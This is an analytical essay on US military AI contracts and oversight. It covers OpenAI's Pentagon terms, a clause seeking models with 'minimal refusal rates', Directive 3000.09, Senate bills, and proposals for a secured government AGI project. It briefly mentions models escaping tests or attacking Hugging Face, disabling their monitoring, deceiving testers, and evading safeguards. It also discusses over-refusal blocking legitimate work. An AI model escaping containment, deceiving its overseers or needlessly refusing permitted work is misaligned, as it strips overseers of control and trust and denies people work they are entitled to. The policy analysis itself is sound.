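The published text also doesn't settle what happens if an OpenAI classifier blocks a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the Pentagon can point to its right to use the system for all lawful purposes. The September appeals ruling against Anthropic strengthened the Pentagon's position, because the court treated such built-in restrictions as grounds for a designation. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it, but it would first have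 to detect the breach on a classified network and then risk the same treatment as Anthropic.

OpenAI's cleared staff might notice a breach, because the February amendment lets its engineers work alongside military commands, close to actual operations. But secrecy rules would limit whom they could tell, and nothing in the published text gives them power to stop a use. The government redacted all of the amendment's section headed "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI papers it received, but this is weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks.

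Developers may not learn how the military uses their models even in a major war. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

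The released papers also show that the Pentagon wanted models that seldom refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, labelled P00003, that required the company to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The updated contract defined these as models built for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify what kinds of request the models should stop refusing, or how few refusals would count as minimal.

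OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the language after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government's handling of the document complicates those denials. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept asked the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon whether the document with the clause was the final one, and the lawyer said it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that answer.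 Days later the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow at some point. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced it by the time The Intercept published its story.

The records show that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals, but they do not show whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's because it covers every contract the company has signed, while the Pentagon's covers only that exact phrase in contracts still active. The correct version of P00003 could show whether OpenAI agreed. The 27 February agreement uses the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted the text under it. The Intercept has a stake because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, though that does not affect what the lawyer wrote.

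A customer proposed the clause for national security uses, so competition for ordinary users does not explain it. Even though it is only a request, it is good evidence of where the pressure on refusals comes from. A written specification could also strengthen a developer's claim to military contractor immunity.

The clause's effect on safety is harder to judge. Khlaaf thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". Officials may instead have wanted a model that helps a bomb disposal team without lecturing it about explosives. Ordinary refusals do get in the way of legitimate government work, as the Centers for Disease Control found in 2025. A model could reach a low refusal rate by distinguishing legitimate requests from dangerous ones more accurately, or by refusing nothing, and the percentage alone would not show which. A better contract would name the tasks a model should perform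 and those it should refuse, and require tests of both.

### Eight companies and fewer ways to say no

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had by then absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, all eight agreed to deploy their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The agreements cover the Pentagon's two highest security levels for cloud computing, including the one for top secret material. It was unclear how many of the companies already had permission to operate at those levels.

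The list includes firms that mainly supply chips or cloud services, so the government has fewer than eight rival frontier models, but it still has enough suppliers to do without any one of them. Emil Michael said the Pentagon had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several suppliers is sensible procurement, and it also reduces each developer's bargaining power. If one company's classifier blocks a task, an officer may be able to switch to another company's model.

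Michael also said the Pentagon was adding open-source models. With these, the military can hold the weights, retrain the model and remove its refusals without asking the developer. OpenAI's safeguards depend on its models running behind its own classifiers, and an open model has no classifiers around it unless the Pentagon builds them.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, welcomed the deals. She thought users who compared several models would learn that each makes different mistakes. She also wanted training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, which had contributed to the Patriot shootdowns. An acceptable-use clause does little to keep a clerk or an intelligence analyst from believing a wrong answer that a model states confidently. By May, more than 1.3 million people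 had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work.

### What the autonomous weapons directive requires

OpenAI's contract cites Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version dates from 25 January 2023.

The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, so a commander might satisfy it by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, and then letting it select individual targets. OpenAI's clause on "human control" may therefore prohibit little, because the policy it depends on uses a different and looser term.

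The directive works mainly through tests and reviews. Developers must verify a weapon's hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts and again before they enter service. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the undersecretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the area and time its commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons, holds the research post, so he also helps decide which of these weapons enter formal development.

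The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Urgency is a reasonable ground for a waiver in wartime, but urgent cases are also those in which commanders are most likely to field a weapon before anyone understands its faults.

The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review, including those that defend a base or a vehicle against sudden attack while an operator supervises and can intervene. Patriot worked this way in 2003, when it killed three friendly aircrew. The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so it does not require review of a language model that reads intelligence reports and recommends targets if an officer then orders the strike. Frontier models are probably more useful in that role than inside a missile, so the best-known safeguard on military AI does not cover one of their most likely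 uses.

The deputy defence secretary issued the directive and can replace it. A law passed in 2023 requires the defence secretary to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, but does not require their approval.

### Principles, framework and strategy

The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles cover more than weapons. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them on the advice of a board of outside experts. They call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the most concrete, because it means being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. The principles set no error rates and no penalty for ignoring them, so their effect depends on whether officials want to apply them.

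President Biden's White House went further in October 2024. Alongside a presidential memorandum, it issued a framework that banned certain uses of AI in national security. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or remove human involvement from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

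For other uses that could do serious harm, the framework set minimum practices. An agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, monitor the system in use and give staff a way to report problems. The agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year, for example if following it would seriously obstruct critical operations. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the framework could apply to a model that only gives advice, including advice on targets.

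President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies that followed from it. The revocation did not directly cancel the framework, which rests on the separate memorandum, but it left the framework's standing doubtful. An agency could stop following the framework without breaking a statute.

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 changed the Pentagon's priorities by treating moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. It ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into contracts and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in a post on longform.social. It also listed testing and certification as obstacles to faster deployment, and created a board that can waive requirements not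 set by statute.

Two parts of the strategy therefore conflict. Officials tell suppliers that they need no limits of their own because the military follows the law and its own policies, but the board can set aside policies that slow deployment. The danger may be limited, because officials may use the board mainly to set aside paperwork requirements, and Directive 3000.09 has its own waiver procedure. But a supplier that signed a lawful-use clause because it relied on the Pentagon's testing rules has no assurance that those rules will last as long as its contract.

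| Rule | Source | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional limits on searches | Fourth Amendment | Courts interpret it, and only an amendment can change it |
| Foreign intelligence surveillance law | Statute of 1978, as amended | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 on intelligence | President, 1981 | The president |
| National security AI framework | White House, 2024 | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | Deputy defence secretary, 2023 | The secretary or deputy secretary |
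| AI principles | Defence secretary, 2020 | The secretary |
| AI strategy | Defence secretary, 2026 | The secretary |

OpenAI's contract cites the first three of these rules as well as the directive. The laws of war also bind American forces, whatever the secretary decides. They require commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. There is no agreement on how accurate an AI system must be before a commander may rely on it for those judgements, and an official can rewrite most of the documents that might contain an answer.

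### What Congress may fix in law

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its version for fiscal year 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Senator Mark Kelly contributed the requirement that people keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

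The committee's bill would write the directive's review process into law, so a deputy secretary could no longer abolish it with a new directive. The bill also makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records could let investigators work out why a weapon attacked the wrong people, which the current phrase does not guarantee.

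The same bill would ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That would protect foreign visitors, whom OpenAI's clause mostly leaves out. However, the Arms Control Association found the bill's surveillance language less specific than that of other Democratic proposals.

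The Coons bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) sorts autonomous weapons into Level 1, for those that pose little or no risk to life if they fail, and Level 2, for those that pose a moderate to high risk. This is cruder than the Pentagon's ordinary safety standard, which has four grades of severity, but Congress itself would be requiring that risk determine the amount of human judgment. The stated purpose is to protect Pentagon personnel and civilians, which, read narrowly, would leave out allied soldiers such as the crew of the British Tornado.

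The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. It would have the independent test office do much of the checking, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. If the office has too few people to do the tests, a legal duty to test will have little effect.

The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but somebody still has to act on them, which did not happen with Patriot. Other headings in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) point to biosecurity requirements for AI models the Pentagon buys and "insider threat reporting" by large AI contractors.

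That last heading resembles the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a separate bill that Gillibrand and a Republican, Jim Banks, put forward in October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to further conditions. They would have to tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who can access their model weights, and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate.

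The bill sets two reporting deadlines. A company must report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It must report a serious flaw in a model, or worrying behaviour by the model, within seven days of finding that the problem is material. The second deadline is less strict than it looks, because the company can spend weeks deciding whether a problem is material.

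Gillibrand presented the bill as a set of missing "commonsense guardrails", while Banks stressed adversaries who want to steal American technology. The reporting duty appeals both to people who fear the models and to people who fear China, much as the security framing won support for CAISI. The bill would turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty for the largest contractors, but the reports would go to the Pentagon, so the public might learn no more than before.

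None of this was law by late October. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) records that the House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July, with an unrelated measure on voter eligibility attached. In the Senate, a motion to begin considering the committee's version failed on 14 July, with 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60. Breaking Defense's *Senate Democrats block NDAA amid concerns on Iran War, budget topline* (2026) attributes the defeat to opposition to the war in Iran and to the growth in military spending. Reed, whose AI rules were in the bill, said Congress could revive it quickly if "stars align".

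On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still described the Senate text as the committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the final act. On average, Congress has passed the defence act 45 days into the fiscal year, which would have been mid-November. Any bill it does not finish by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress. Even if the act passes, negotiators may drop the AI rules to reconcile the House and Senate versions.

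### Europe's exemption

European law leaves a similar gap. The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The Act justifies this exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is the better framework for weapons. As a result, each country decides how to test its military AI systems.

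The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a police force borrows a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. The exemption also refers to AI systems, not to the general-purpose models they are built on. A developer that sells a model to the European public therefore keeps its duties for that model even if it also supplies an army. It could still build the army a version with fewer refusals, and the AI Office would probably have no power over that version if it were made and used only for defence.

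The contracts replaced many of the developers' usage limits with the government's own rules, although OpenAI obtained a limit on surveillance that appears to go beyond existing law. The Pentagon tried to make the models refuse fewer requests, but redactions hide how far it succeeded. Testing now draws on military data and expert briefings, but only the developers and their customer see the results. OpenAI added classifiers and security-cleared staff to its classified work, but outsiders cannot see whether they have ever stopped anything.

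## Proposals for a government-secured AI project

In the cases from 2024 to 2026, private companies developed the frontier models, and the government bought, tested or restricted them. Several proposals would put development itself under state protection or control. Such a project would probably guard model weights better than companies do now. Its managers would also decide who may work on a model, who may test it and whom employees may tell about their concerns.

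### From forecast to programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In "IV. The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. He thought this could happen without outright nationalization. The leading developers might merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with cloud providers and the state, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

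By December 2026 this forecast had partly come true. The government had forced one company to withdraw a model and asked three to pause research on code-breaking, but the leading developers were still separate, competing companies.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the idea its top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). MeriTalk quotes the recommendation as calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted agencies to be able to sign long contracts with AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the project's supplies its highest priority rating. It set no safety conditions, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to buy time for safety. It also offered little evidence that China had started such a race.

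Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They expected China to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. China could hack the training runs and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and wanted governments to keep it stable. They also wanted governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and rogue states.

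Deterrence of this kind works better if each government knows roughly what the other is building. If a site kept out every Chinese spy, Beijing wouldn't know what was being built there, and it might attack a harmless training run or fail to stop a dangerous one. The strategy is therefore hard to combine with total secrecy, even if both governments agree that nobody should steal model weights.

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to an actual government project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Energy Department to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to use them to train scientific models and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. It covers fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. In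 December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The mission is limited to scientific research, and the companies keep control of their own frontier models and weights. But the order requires the department to vet users and set security standards for outside partners, and a larger project would need both measures.

### What the highest security level demands

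Better protection of model weights is the main safety benefit a secured project could offer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND, defines five security levels based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
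| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To reach level 5, a developer would have to keep the weights on an isolated network and give very few people access to them. It would also have to inspect equipment, watch for disloyal staff and check that suppliers had not tampered with the hardware. RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach this level and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

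Limiting how fast data can leave the building can help protect a model's weights from theft. A large model's weights take up far more space than its answers, so a limit can slow theft while still letting answers through. If the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief who controlled the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy them. At a tenth of that speed, copying would take more than seven months, which gives guards much longer to notice. Anthropic introduced an early form of this limit in May 2025.

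A limit of one megabyte a second would be a serious problem for a public product, because at 200 characters a second for each user it could serve only about 5,000 people at once. The strictest security therefore suits a model that only researchers use. It would also help contain the model, since an isolated network has fewer routes to the internet for a model that tries to break out, as several did in the summer of 2026.

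No public evidence shows that any leading developer is close to level 5. Anthropic's May 2025 protections were not designed to stop states that specifically targeted the company. A year later, *After Mythos* (Rosen and Covino), a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged most frontier companies vulnerable to "highly capable state and criminal actors". If that is right about criminals, most companies had not firmly reached level 3. Developers do not publish independent ratings of their security, so outsiders cannot measure precisely how far they are from level 5.

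A government can make a developer secure its model without owning the model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND study, examined how American industries such as nuclear power, electricity and health care enforce security rules. It found that a scheme needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, and ways to check compliance and enforce the rules. Where one of these was weak, companies left more gaps in their security.

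They then compared four arrangements for AI:

| Arrangement | Who must comply | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards in law | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want government business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Nobody | Low | Low |

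Under the legal standards, a new institute in the Commerce Department could inspect developers, have government hackers test their defences, and fine or suspend those that failed. It would protect whistleblowers and publicly name companies that broke the rules. The ratings are the researchers' judgement, and AI has little history of security failures to test them against. Still, commercial nuclear plants show that private owners can run dangerous facilities under compulsory security rules. Even without new rules, the government could give developers more access to its hackers and staff-vetting programmes.

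Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up if AI began to improve itself within a year. That is a reason to write the rules early, but it does not show that a new government project could organize any faster. He concedes that the Manhattan Project began late, and that officials gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 at first.

### Who could work on the model or test it

The US government normally gives security clearances only to citizens, with narrow exceptions. AI companies depend heavily on researchers from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and estimated that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions came from China and 37 per cent from the United States. It judged origin by where people earned their first degree, and some have surely become citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude fewer people than these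 figures suggest. The rule could still remove specialists whom a safety team would struggle to replace.

Officials divide secret work into compartments, so that even people with clearances see only what their task requires. This limits the damage one spy can do, but it can also keep testers from finding the cause of a fault. A tester who finds that a model lies about its results may need the training records to find out why, and those may be in a different compartment.

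Outside evaluators would need clearances too, and the government would decide what they could publish. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research took on the investigation. *Locked Down*, an essay by Leicht from the summer of 2026, argues that safety researchers would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had investigated instead.

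The government could give some outside experts security clearances in advance. Rosen and Covino propose a National AI Reserve Corps of vetted experts who could join the government temporarily in a crisis, when they might otherwise wait months for a clearance. But once the government employed them, they would no longer be outside evaluators and could not freely publish their findings. A permanent panel with its own staff and the right to report to Congress would be more independent.

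### Whom an employee could tell

Staff on a classified project would keep some legal protection against retaliation, but far fewer people could lawfully hear their concerns.

| Setting | Main protection | Who may receive a report | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer in California | Senate Bill 53 | Certain managers and colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Mainly protects staff who handle critical safety risks |
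| Pentagon contractor | Section 4701 of Title 10 | Certain managers, inspectors general, Congress, contract officials, law enforcement, courts | Does not cover work for intelligence agencies |
| Civilian federal employee | Whistleblower Protection Act | Almost anyone if the information is not secret, otherwise mainly inspectors general and the Office of Special Counsel | Does not cover intelligence agencies |
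| Intelligence employee or contractor | Section 3234 of Title 50 | Certain superiors, inspectors general, the congressional intelligence committees | Appeals stay inside the executive branch |

California's law would help less once the federal government was in charge, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activity. It also requires a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and the law for Pentagon contractors uses nearly the same words. An engineer who has watched a model disable its monitoring could probably meet that test, but one who only suspects that the next model will deceive its testers might not, although that is the warning managers most need before training begins.

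None of these laws protects an employee who gives classified information to a journalist. Publicity mattered in the nuclear programme, where the Air Force took the SRAM-A missile off alert only after Sandia's concerns became public. Inspectors general and congressional committees can read secret reports, but they may lack the technical staff to judge them.

Managers can also retaliate by taking away an employee's security clearance, which the employee needs to do the work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal appeals board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have mostly stayed out of such decisions since. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a protected report, but the employee has to appeal within the executive branch. A government that wanted honest warnings from its own project would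 need to have someone outside the control of the project's managers decide these appeals.

### Would one project slow down?

The main safety argument for a single project is that it would have more time. Competing companies fear that a pause will hand the lead to a rival. A project with no domestic rival could, in Aschenbrenner's words, "spend some of our lead" on safety. His example is delaying the next training run by three months because tests of the model's alignment are unclear.

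This works only if the lead is long enough. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier, so a three-month delay would leave four or five. But one of Reuters' sources on the code-breaking pause cited estimates of only 90 days, in which case the same delay would use up the whole lead. The best reason to connect security with safety is that theft could eliminate the lead overnight, leaving the developer no room for a delay.

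The project's managers also have to be willing to slow down. The Manhattan Project continued even after its leaders learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Aschenbrenner was "not confident" that a government project would handle these choices competently, but he thought startups would do worse. Anthropic's decision to postpone training while it had rivals close behind is some evidence against him, though a delay of about two months does not show that the company would accept a much longer one.

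Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project succeeds. Racing would also leave less time to learn how to control the AI, and a successful project could give its leaders enough power to escape democratic checks. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual restraint if each could count on the other.

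An example with invented numbers illustrates how this differs from an ordinary arms race. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is better when p is above two-thirds, so inspections that made each side more confident that the other is holding back could prevent a race. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 3p + 2 on average, which is higher than 4p whatever the rival does.

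The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether winning the race would be better than mutual restraint. People who think the winner could control its AI, and that a rival would not dare to attack, will prefer to race. Anyone who doubts either claim will want an agreement, which would need inspections that can catch a hidden project. Katzke and Futerman argue persuasively that a public race for a decisive weapon would alarm China, but they are less convincing on whether either government could verify the other's restraint.

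*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares a single Western project with several. It finds the effect on racing unclear, because a merger would end competition between Western developers but might make China race harder. The effect on security is also unclear, because a government could protect one site better than several, but that site would attract bigger attacks. The clearest effect is that a merger would concentrate power, since several developers can limit one another, while the leaders of a single project would have the best AI to themselves. The paper concludes, with some uncertainty, that merging the projects would be a mistake.

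Aschenbrenner also fears concentrated power, but in private hands. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders are better safeguards than a company board. This is a fair objection to private control, but courts and voters can check only a project they know about. A military that replaced many of its people with AI models trained for "minimal refusal rates", the phrase in the Pentagon's contract language, could also lose much of the protection that comes from people refusing illegal orders.

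### Keeping civilians in charge of oversight

The strongest alternatives accept that the government will protect frontier AI more closely, and try to stop any one part of the government from controlling everything. Leicht expects the executive to keep tightening its control after each alarming incident. In this view, AI is easier to control than encryption, which escaped government control because software spreads easily, while AI depends on large data centres, scarce chips and nervous investors. The NSA's early access to new models makes tighter control easier, since officials can delay a release by taking longer over the tests.

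Leicht therefore proposes keeping a role for civilian agencies, strengthening protection for whistleblowers in the defence industry, and creating an incident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a crash but does not regulate airlines. Leicht also wants outside evaluators to become good enough that intelligence agencies can no longer claim to be the only experts. Leicht admits that none of these measures would stop a determined president, but they are meant to give officials who do not want the job an easy way to leave some of it to others.

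Leicht also supports the FRONTIER Act and wants Congress to act quickly, because legislatures often hand the executive too much power after a crisis. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, the draft that would have CAISI license independent auditors. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that the draft would have required developers with revenues above $500 million to publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model and to report accidents to CAISI.

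Rosen and Covino propose leaving AI development with the companies and strengthening the government agencies that work with them. The NSA would offer developers voluntary help with detecting threats, and the government and industry would run a small pilot to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. CAISI would get a basis in law and at least $84 million a year, more than five times its 2026 budget. It would also test for loss of control and examine models that companies use only internally, which the existing agreements may not cover.

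But they would make the director of national intelligence the central point for information about AI risks. An intelligence agency can combine company reports with secret sources, but it may then classify the result, which is the process Leicht warns about. More money alone would not protect CAISI from White House officials who want it to stop publishing. To protect it, a statute would have to require publication and limit the reasons for withholding a finding.

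In November 2026 Amodei outlined a statute that would give the government more power over developers but require it to use that power openly. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would work inside every frontier company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release, but only through a defined process that avoided "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, had proposed weaker outside checks, requiring developers to engage at least one independent evaluator.

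The outline would also slow the use of AI to build better AI. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days voluntarily. If China is only 90 days behind, the longest wait would equal the whole American lead, though the company's human researchers could keep working during it. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter chip controls and better security for model weights.

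This outline answers several objections to the June export order. Developers would know who decides and by what procedure, and the tests would cover more than hacking. The procedure would restrain officials less if the Commerce Department could still stop a model with a private letter, so a statute would need to make the procedure the only way to block a model, except perhaps in a brief emergency. Licensed testing could also favour large companies that can afford it, such as Anthropic.

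Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto any regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now support safety rules. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
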